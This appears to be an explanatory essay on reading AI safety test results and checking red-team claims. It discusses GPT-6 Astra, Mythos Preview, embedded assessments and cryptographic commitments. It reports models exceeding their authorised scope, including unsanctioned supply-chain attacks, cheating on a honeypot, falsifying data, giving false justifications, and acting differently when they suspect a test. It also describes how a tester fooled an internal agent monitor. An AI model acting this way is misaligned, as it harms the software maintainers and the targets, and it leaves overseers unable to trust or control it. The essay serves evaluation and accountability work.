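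Astra clearly behaves differently from Sol on this test, and a small number of runs is enough to show it. If Astra had shared Sol's rate of 56 per cent, the chance of just five clean runs in a row would have been 0.44^5, or less than 2 per cent. But a company that wants to give the model thousands of difficult tasks needs to know how close Astra's true rate is to zero, which is much less certain.

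The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If OpenAI ran 20 problems 20 times each, it had 400 runs but only 20 different situations, and the honeypots were just two planted services. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to warn that zero attacks in these tests don't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

### A confidence interval for the supply-chain attacks

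Some counts from AISI's tests of Astra are public. AISI put the model in simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, including the volunteers who maintain open-source software. AISI recorded whether Astra tried to slip malicious code into that software to reach its target.

Two different rates have been published for how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. OpenAI's system card reports them in 60 of 499 samples, or 12.0 per cent. AISI's own report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), came out at the end of September and puts the rate at 29 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply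 chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2 and 6.3 per cent. AISI ran each of 90 scenarios five times, for a total of about 450 runs.

A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far luck alone could have moved such a figure. The usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is now the observed rate. For 60 of 499, the square root comes to 0.0146, so the interval is 12.0 plus or minus 2.9 points, or roughly 9 to 15 per cent. For 29.2 per cent of 450 runs, it is about 25 to 33 per cent.

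These intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. AISI had also changed the test. Astra had noticed flaws in the early simulation, so Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model better tools and told it to fix its mistakes. They may also have counted attacks differently, since OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear how far an attack had to go to be among the 60. A confidence interval covers only chance variation between repeats of the same test, and changing the test can move the rate much further.

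Five runs of one scenario are also less informative than five separate scenarios. In the worst case, where all five runs always give the same result, AISI effectively has 90 observations. Astra's interval then widens to about 20 to 39 per cent, and Sol's to about 1 to 11 per cent. The intervals still don't overlap, so the finding that Astra did this more often than Sol holds up. The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence, because AISI tested that model on a smaller set of scenarios.

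Souly and colleagues also checked whether clearer instructions would help. They took the ten scenarios that had most often triggered attacks by Astra in early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Luck can't explain a drop that large, but the new rate is imprecise. An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, puts the new rate at about 2 to 20 per cent. A customer could conclude that the added sentence helped a great deal, but not whether it made Astra safe enough.

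### Repeated attempts

People who want to misuse a model can keep trying, and they may need to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts is still likely to fail at least once if an attacker keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300.

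This calculation is unreliable for Astra's refusal rate because real attempts aren't independent. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. With p = 0.085, the calculation gives an attacker a 59 per cent chance of success within ten attempts. But the 91.5 per cent is an average over many different prompts. Astra may refuse most of them every time and comply with a few every time, in which case success would depend on the prompt, and repeating it would make no difference. Attackers also improve their chances by learning from refusals, and the lab can reduce them by banning accounts or fixing the weakness.

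OpenAI also measured the refusal rate without the classifiers that protect the product, so an attacker who got past the model's refusal would usually face another barrier. The prompts came from AI attackers that OpenAI had told to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score is partly a result of how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, in case Astra had only learned to refuse the attackers it was trained against. The width of the published confidence interval, 88.4 to 94.4 per cent, suggests that the test used roughly 350 prompts. Astra's improvement over Sol on these prompts is real, but its score doesn't show what fraction of actual attacks would fail.

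Measuring repeated attempts directly is better. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, it estimated that attacks would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol. Astra coincidentally also failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of jailbreak prompts, but that figure doesn't allow for 15 attempts. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent, a success rate of 8.5 per cent over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 per cent for each.

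Capability scores have the same ambiguity. Astra solved nine of ten long hacking tasks from Irregular at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying after a failure, and the second to one who would be caught after a single failure.

### How the scenario determines the rate

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Cheating meant taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. On OpenAI's honeypot, the same model did something similar more than half the time. OpenAI had deliberately picked problems so hard that a model could rarely solve them honestly. Such problems provoke cheating, so the honeypot result is a poor estimate of how common cheating is.

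Astra's results vary even more. For each of five tests, the table shows how often Astra and Sol did something they shouldn't have. The figures for the supply-chain attacks come from AISI's later report, and the rest come from OpenAI's system card.

| Test | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot during very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Supply-chain attack during simulated hacking challenges | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |
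| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
| Harmful side effects in office tasks, with default instructions | OpenAI | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Astra looks safer than Sol in four of these tests and much more dangerous in AISI's. All the results could be correct, because the set-ups differed. The honeypot was part of the test's own equipment, whereas AISI offered the model targets on the internet and usually began with a summary of everything that had already failed. AISI's set-up also answered every question with an automated message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs and treated that message as permission in 44 per cent. The message is standard in such tests. It arguably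 encourages the model to go ahead, but Astra sometimes did so after noting that no human had written it.

The replayed coding tasks are the closest to ordinary work, because OpenAI took them from its staff's real use of Codex. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600. This rate is the most useful of these figures for estimating how often an OpenAI programmer would run into serious trouble. It is little help in predicting what Astra would do when stuck on a nearly impossible hacking task with an open internet connection, which is how the summer's accidents began.

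This behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. OpenAI disclosed that an AISI test with live internet access had led to 19 out-of-scope events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest caused by another lab's models. AISI later tested several models in simulations based on such events. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of them sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. The incidents show that the simulations are relevant, but they don't make the 29.2 per cent figure a forecast of real-world behaviour.

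Some critics thought Astra's zeros were a bad sign. Transformer quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. He suspected that OpenAI had fixed specific problems only superficially, without changing the drives behind them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, developed the argument. Astra scored zero on narrow tests of known problems but was only two or three times better than Sol on broad ones, as one would expect if OpenAI had fixed problems one at a time.

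The pattern is real, but the post overstates it. OpenAI reported low-severity flags in 13.6 per cent of coding tasks for Astra and 19.5 per cent for Sol, which the post calls "almost exactly as common". The gap in the office tasks was also more than fivefold without the instructions about when to ask for confirmation. Another explanation for the pattern is that OpenAI designed the honeypot after an incident involving its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly on it and any general improvement would look largest there. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. AISI's results support Greenblatt's view more strongly, because they show a related fault persisting in a test that OpenAI didn't design.

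### Whether the model knew it was in a test

Even a very large sample can mislead if the model behaves better because it suspects a test. In Apollo's experiment, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would do. By the rule of three, the true rate under those conditions is below 0.015 per cent. But in Apollo's tests Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, and at the highest reasoning setting it did so in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned.

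Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified attacking AISI's targets on the grounds that they were simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly spotted a simulation, then 29.2 per cent overstates the danger. Souly and colleagues doubted that awareness fully explained the attacks. Astra often attacked while unsure whether its target was real, and some of its reasons were false. It claimed, for instance, that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. It may have come up with this reason after deciding to attack. The researchers said they couldn't determine how much awareness had contributed to the higher rate.

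To partly check whether a model behaved better because it recognised a test, testers can set aside the runs in which it mentioned one. OpenAI did this for the coding tasks, where Astra mentioned a test 9.6 per cent of the time and Sol 2.8 per cent. In the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but the check misses cases where a model recognises a test and doesn't write that down. Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

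### Grading errors

Another AI model usually decides which runs count as failures, because there are thousands of transcripts to read, and AI judges can disagree widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence had five AI judges from different companies re-examine all 6,840 apparent jailbreaks of three Anthropic models. He counted an attempt as a success only if at least four judges agreed. The share rated harmful ranged from 20 per cent to 66.5 per cent, depending on the judge. A researcher using only one judge could therefore have reported more than three times as many jailbreaks as a researcher using another, from the same transcripts.

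When the panel judged the answers, attacks succeeded overall in 2.72 per cent of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of its higher rate. The Fable 5 result is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that the model's safeguards held against serious attacks, because Franco counted any answer his panel considered harmful as a success.

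Small error rates matter most when the behaviour is rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 54 false alarms over 54,218 coding tasks, more than the 34 serious flags Astra received. OpenAI's monitor must have a lower false-alarm rate than that, but outsiders don't know how many of the 34 flags were genuine.

A judge can also miss things. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's tend to be shorter and contain less evidence of misbehaviour. Some of its apparent improvement over Sol might therefore be misbehaviour that the judge missed. However, in other tests Astra's actions alone revealed misbehaviour more often than Sol's did. AISI's tools also sometimes overlooked passages in which Astra called its surroundings simulated, because its reasoning was so unlike that of earlier models. AISI therefore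 examined each message separately and had people check the AI judges' work.

### Whether the tested version is the released one

Labs often test a model before they have finished it, or in a form that customers won't get. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. AISI switched off the classifiers, which is the right choice for studying the model's own tendencies but probably gives a higher rate of misbehaviour than the protected product would show. Some of the capability scores OpenAI published on 1 September came from a configuration with the wider access it planned to give approved defenders. Ordinary customers would find the model less capable of hacking because their version refuses more requests.

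The tests also change. On 22 September OpenAI added results from slightly updated versions of its alignment tests, in which Sol's honeypot rate was 59.6 per cent, up from 55.4. If there were about 300 runs, the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Readers who compare scores from two system cards should first check that the lab ran the same version of the test.

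### Finding a flaw and finding none

A single reproducible jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but it doesn't show how often the safeguard fails, because red-teamers search where they expect trouble. AISI's ten most provocative scenarios led to full attacks in 52 per cent of runs, far above the rate for the other 90 scenarios. Amazon's researchers likewise proved that they could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but their result doesn't show how often other people would do so.

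A red-team result is harder to interpret when the testers find nothing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a serious jailbreak. If one team had a 90 per cent chance of finding such a jailbreak if it existed, then its failure to find one lowers the probability that it exists to about 9 per cent. If another team had only a 10 per cent chance, its failure lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent. Both teams would report "no serious jailbreak found", so outsiders can tell the two results apart only if they know how long each team worked, how skilled it was and what access it had.

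OpenAI published part of this record for Astra. One portion of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, excluding the computing power the attacking models needed. The attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made their job easier than a real attacker's. The four outside firms that found no severe jailbreak also had help, because they could see which layer of the defences had blocked them. But OpenAI didn't publish how many hours those firms spent, so it's hard to judge how much their result shows.

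A test's time limit alone can turn a success into a failure. In December AISI published results from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's median time as 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run at 40 hours, it would have recorded more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

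Even 11 successes in 11 attempts don't show that a model will always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 76 per cent would still produce that result 5 per cent of the time. The test conditions also favoured the models. No human defenders were watching, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the network's external machines. AISI therefore showed that Astra could take over this network from that starting point, but didn't test whether it could get in from outside while a security team was trying to stop it.

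## How outsiders can check a red-team claim

When a lab holds back a model, the public can't run it to repeat the test that the lab gives as its reason. This makes the most serious claims the hardest to check. Any doctor with a ChatGPT account can check whether the released model gives bad medical advice, but finding out how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work requires access from OpenAI.

Outsiders can check a red-team claim in several ways. With the least access, they can read what a lab publishes about its tests, or hold the lab to a text it promises to reveal later. They can also test a released model themselves. With the lab's agreement, they can test an unreleased model or work inside the company for a while. Deeper access gives better evidence, but labs have more reasons to refuse it.

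### Why labs keep details secret

Some test results would help people do harm if they were published. A transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen is a set of instructions, and a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards will work for other people too. Details of a software flaw are dangerous until somebody fixes the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. The paper acknowledges that this made some of its claims hard to verify.

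The danger from a software flaw usually ends once people have installed a fix, and some flaws never endanger anyone. Anthropic openly described an attack Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, because it affected no system in use. Jailbreaks can stay dangerous much longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI flaws without a known fix may need longer delays before disclosure. Their argument is reasonable, but a lab could use it to keep a jailbreak secret indefinitely.

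Evaluators also keep test questions private because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being any more capable. Finally, labs want to protect trade secrets such as their training methods and monitoring systems. This is a good reason to withhold how a lab trained a model, but a poor one to withhold how often the model exceeded its authorisation, since a competitor would learn very little from the rate.

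### Published transcripts and test materials

The easiest check is to read the evidence. When a lab or evaluator publishes its prompts, the model's answers, the scoring rules and the number of runs, outsiders can score the answers again, look for faults in the scenario, and see whether a "deceptive" answer was a lie or a careless omission. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge a test's limits and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible. It makes an exception for dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks, which evaluators can withhold. AISI's summary of the piece calls this "selective disclosure".

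The main weakness of published transcripts is that the lab chooses which ones to release. A lab that picks ten out of 50,000 can make a model look much better or worse than it is. Readers can see from ten transcripts what a failure looks like, but they can't estimate how often it happens unless the transcripts were drawn at random, and they have to trust the lab about that. They also have to trust that the transcripts are complete and come from the model the lab names.

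Outsiders can also compare published scores across many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this with about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to judge Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. But if a lab cancels a model, there may be no published scores to compare.

### Cryptographic commitments

A lab that can't publish a finding yet can commit to it using a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

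Anthropic used this method for Mythos Preview findings that it couldn't describe in April. One of them was a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud company's customers separate when they share a computer. The procedure is:

1. Anthropic writes a document that demonstrates the flaw and keeps it private.
2. It runs the document through a standard hash function called SHA-3, which gives a string of 56 characters beginning "b63304b2".
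3. It publishes the string, without naming the software.
4. It tells the software's maker about the flaw privately, so that the maker can fix it.
5. It publishes the document once this process is complete, and no later than 135 days after telling the maker.
6. Anyone can run the published document through SHA-3 and compare the result with the string that Anthropic published in April.

If the strings match, the document existed when the string was published and nobody has altered it since. A match doesn't show that the document is correct. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A file might also describe a flaw that doesn't exist, or one that a person found without the model's help.

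*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties that cryptographers require of a commitment. It must be hiding, so that outsiders learn nothing about the text, and binding, so that the lab can't later pass off a different text as the original. A plain hash hides a text only if people can't guess it. Suppose OpenAI had hashed the sentence "GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work in 14.2 per cent of runs". Anyone who guessed the wording could hash all 1,001 versions from 0.0 to 100.0 per cent and see which one matched. To prevent this, a lab can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveal both later. A detailed bug report is hard to guess even without the random number.

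Outsiders also need to know when the lab made the commitment. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of its hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Anthropic warns that the commitment dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed a hash. An independent copy is better evidence because Anthropic can't edit it. For example, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the headline figures to a public security mailing list on 23 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws. Anyone can archive the hashes in the same way to show that they existed by a certain date.

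A dishonest lab could commit to many claims and reveal only those that turned out well. To guard against this, Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), outsiders can see when Anthropic has withdrawn an entry, for example because the bug was already known. But if Anthropic withdraws it before revealing the finding, they see only the hash and the date and never learn what the claim was. The ledger is also useful only if Anthropic reveals its findings on time. VulnCheck, a security company, called the ledger a meaningful first step but pointed out that 168 findings were about to reach their 90-day deadline.

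Outsiders need other evidence that the findings are correct. By November, security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings from its models and confirmed 94.2 per cent of them, all but 367. Software makers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them. A patch is stronger evidence than a confirmation, because the maker knows the software and doesn't work for Anthropic.

This method would work well for a cancelled model. OpenAI could have published a hash of its test report on GPT-6.1 Astra on the day it dropped the model, then released the report months later. Committing to a pass mark before running a test would be even more useful, because outsiders could later confirm that the lab hadn't changed the mark after seeing the score. Hashes keep trade secrets and unpatched flaws hidden until the lab releases the text, but they are less suitable for a jailbreak that nobody knows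 how to fix, because it may never be safe to release the details.

A company could also commit to the weights that an auditor examined. It could later use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing those weights, that its product's answers come from them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes this as a protection against companies that pass an audit with one model and then sell another. A company should commit before it sees the audit questions, since otherwise it could train a model specifically to pass.

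### Repeating a test on a released model

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without asking the lab's permission and publish the results without its approval. They need an account, money and a suitable test. FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four models this way.

Members of the public can also take part in red-teaming. In late 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 US residents in a red-teaming exercise on three language models, as part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that such exercises can make up for weaknesses of labs' own red teams, which often lack diversity and look for harms defined by the developer. The tasks were fairly tame, such as trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner or spoilers from a film guide. A large and varied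 group is good at finding everyday failures that a lab hasn't thought of, but few of its members could judge whether a model's cyberattack or laboratory protocol would work.

Testing a released model also can't confirm what a lab found in a different model that it held back. For example, outsiders can measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra misreports its work, but OpenAI may have fixed the problem before releasing it, so a good result wouldn't show how large the problem was in GPT-6.1 Astra.

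### The obstacles to testing Fable 5

Even a publicly available model can be hard to test. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the newsletter The Batch described several problems that independent testers had with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, such as its coding tool Claude Code, flagged prompts went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The app recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

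Most testers used Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs can use the model. When a prompt was flagged, the API returned a refusal. Testers could count this as a failure or have Opus 4.8 answer instead, and the choice could change the results greatly. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused prompts. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 fell to 94th place with 55.56 per cent. Its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent.

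Artificial Analysis, which had tested Fable 5 before its launch, found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8 per cent of tasks in its main index, and published a single score combining both models' results. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of them, sometimes switching models halfway through. It gave separate pass rates of 22.8 per cent for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 per cent for tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. Separate rates are more informative, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the switch lowered the score.

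Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, didn't run its verified evaluation because it refused to put its private questions at risk. Some other evaluators withheld private prompts.

The Batch concluded that Anthropic's safety measures had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is fair for biology and cybersecurity, where a red-team claim would matter most, but too strong for ordinary work, where the classifiers rarely intervened. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Customers can still use a score that reflects both the model and its safeguards to judge what they will get. To learn whether the underlying model is dangerous, a tester would have needed Mythos 5, which wasn't on public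 sale.

In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anyone who used Claude Code to repeat Amazon's test in the three days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 could therefore have received a correct answer from Opus 4.8 and wrongly concluded that the jailbreak had worked on Fable 5.

### Testing before release

An outsider needs the lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The lab usually gives an evaluator remote access to a nearly finished version, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and the evaluator runs its own tests. This access let AISI publish *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* about a model the public couldn't use, and let CAISI test the safeguards on Fable 5. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, asks for versions as close as possible to the ones customers will get, including the tools and safeguards. It follows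 a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.

A lab can let an outside evaluator test its model without publishing anything dangerous, as long as it trusts the evaluator with the dangerous material. The public then gets a second opinion from somebody who has used the model, which is much better evidence than a transcript the lab has chosen. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, writes that outside assessments can confirm a lab's results, make them more robust by adding independent methods, and supply expertise the lab lacks. Only some of this helps the public, because an evaluator who lends the lab expertise may improve its tests without telling outsiders what they found.

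Pre-release tests also tend to be short, and the lab decides when they start. Labs usually arrange them for models they plan to release, so a model that a lab cancels early or builds only for its own staff may never get one. Anthropic's Model 2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra are the sort of models that can go without such a test.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, answered a detailed questionnaire, and let METR publish its conclusions without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context from the report without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where evidence is missing.

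### Assessors inside the lab

A model's behaviour in a test doesn't show whether the company's monitors would catch the same behaviour outside the test, or whether staff act on warnings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) sets out how evaluators could examine such questions from inside the company. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power stations, large banks and slaughterhouses.

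METR carried out the first such test in March 2026, when a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The attacker found that changing a single setting made the system misidentify an agent's activity, so the monitors ignored it. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The attacker also found a flaw that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

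The second assessment, at OpenAI in July and August, showed that on-site access isn't enough. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR also published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, after its evaluators had worked with deep access to the company's systems.

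Charnock and colleagues describe three kinds of access and recommend combining them, because evaluators can then check one source against another:

- **Infrastructure:** evaluators can attack monitors, classifiers and isolated test environments directly, and see how these work together. But they may set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and the lab has to expose valuable technology.
- **Staff:** interviews, meetings and internal messages reveal things that nobody has written down. Employees may censor themselves, or reveal secrets that have nothing to do with safety.
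- **Documents:** incident logs, agent transcripts and board minutes let evaluators compare what the company says in public with its own records. Lawyers may have to review them first, and a court could later order their release. A US federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

One recommendation is that labs give evaluators any further information they ask for unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. The lab can protect itself by vetting evaluators, giving them company laptops and stopping them from taking copies away. On-site testing is in one respect safer for the lab than remote testing, since nobody has to send passwords or sensitive data over the internet. But controlling the evaluators' notes and movements too tightly can stop them from following up on something unexpected.

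The timing of reviews also matters. Reviews held only at the lab's request are easy to arrange, but a lab may ask for one when it expects good news. Regular reviews give the lab time to tidy up beforehand, and surprise visits are expensive to organise. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, because AI companies change their models and monitors so often that a single review soon goes out of date. But evaluators who spend years with the same company may become too friendly with it, and evaluation organisations are short of qualified people.

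### What embedded assessors may publish

Outsiders benefit from an embedded assessment only to the extent that they hear about it. Charnock and colleagues compare four options.

| Option | What the public learns | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | Nothing | Least risk of leaks and embarrassment, so labs are more willing to take part | No public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement that a review took place | The lab, the purpose and the dates | Findings stay private | People may assume that the lab passed |
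| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Less work, and less to redact | Readers can't check the evidence, and the two sides may argue over what to include |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and open questions | Readers can judge the conclusions for themselves | More work, more risk of leaks, and longer disputes over redactions |

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The evaluators would decide what the report says, and the lab would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Amodei that would let a lab remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would tell readers whether any redaction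 affects their conclusions.

"Commercially sensitive" is the weakest item on that list. A company could lose customers by disclosing a high rate of misreporting, so its lawyers could argue that the rate is commercially sensitive. With the evaluators' statement about redactions, readers would at least know that something important was missing.

An agreement may also contain an exit clause, which lets the lab block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns the review's purpose and dates. This may persuade a nervous lab to take part, but the lab is most likely to use the clause when the findings are bad, which is when they matter most to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that labs can't block publication. The review of the Hugging Face incident lacked strong protections of this kind. METR and Redwood Research published a detailed account of their methods,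 evidence and limits, but OpenAI had the right to redact any nonpublic information except the agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

Labs might object that voluntary assessments put the companies that take part at a disadvantage, since letting evaluators in brings a risk of lawsuits and bad headlines that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could deter companies, but they answer that a review that can't uncover anything embarrassing wouldn't reassure anyone, and that labs may gain credibility by showing how they respond to the findings. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. The objection would be stronger if their competitors refused to do the same for long.

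### The independence of evaluators

All of these arrangements depend on evaluators who are free to displease a lab, and funding is one obstacle. According to a Tech Policy Press article, philanthropy has helped pay for independent assessments, but it is unpredictable and too small. The article proposes that the AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members. An evaluator would then no longer depend on the particular company it was testing, but it would still depend on the industry unless someone independent decided who got the money.

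Labs also usually choose their evaluators and decide whether to have any. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only "when available and feasible". An evaluator who hopes for another contract, or a job at the lab, has a reason to be lenient. In US banking and auditing, some senior examiners must wait a year before working for an institution they have examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods, but note that these could make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts. At a minimum, they want evaluators to keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the lab and payments that depend on the result.

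Rumman Chowdhury complains in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury heads Humane Intelligence, which organises outside tests and would benefit from more of them. But the complaint is true of much of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI designed several of the tests and chose the cut-offs.

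An independent evaluator is of little use to the public if it isn't allowed to publish. Anthropic at first made users of Mythos Preview sign confidentiality agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. In May 2026 it began letting members of Project Glasswing share their findings about software flaws with regulators, industry bodies and the public, Quartz (2026) reported. Until then, outsiders had to rely much more on Anthropic's own account of what the model could do. Government evaluators can face restrictions too; officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

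If only the lab publishes, it can quote the evaluator's most favourable sentence and leave out how long the tests took, what access it refused, or which recommendations it ignored. Anthropic's announcement about Fable 5 included two words of CAISI's verdict. For the supply-chain attack tests of GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could eventually compare OpenAI's summary with AISI's own report. Because AISI was free to publish, they learned how it had changed the test between the two.

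## Whether holding back a model is evidence of danger

When Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, no outside evaluator had published a report on the model, so people had to decide how much to infer from the decision itself. Some thought a company would give up sales of its best product only for a serious reason, while others thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was excellent advertising. Which view is right depends on what a lab gains and loses by holding a model back, and on how easily other people can check its reasons.

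### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company didn't plan to release it generally, but hoped to sell similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

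Project Glasswing gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

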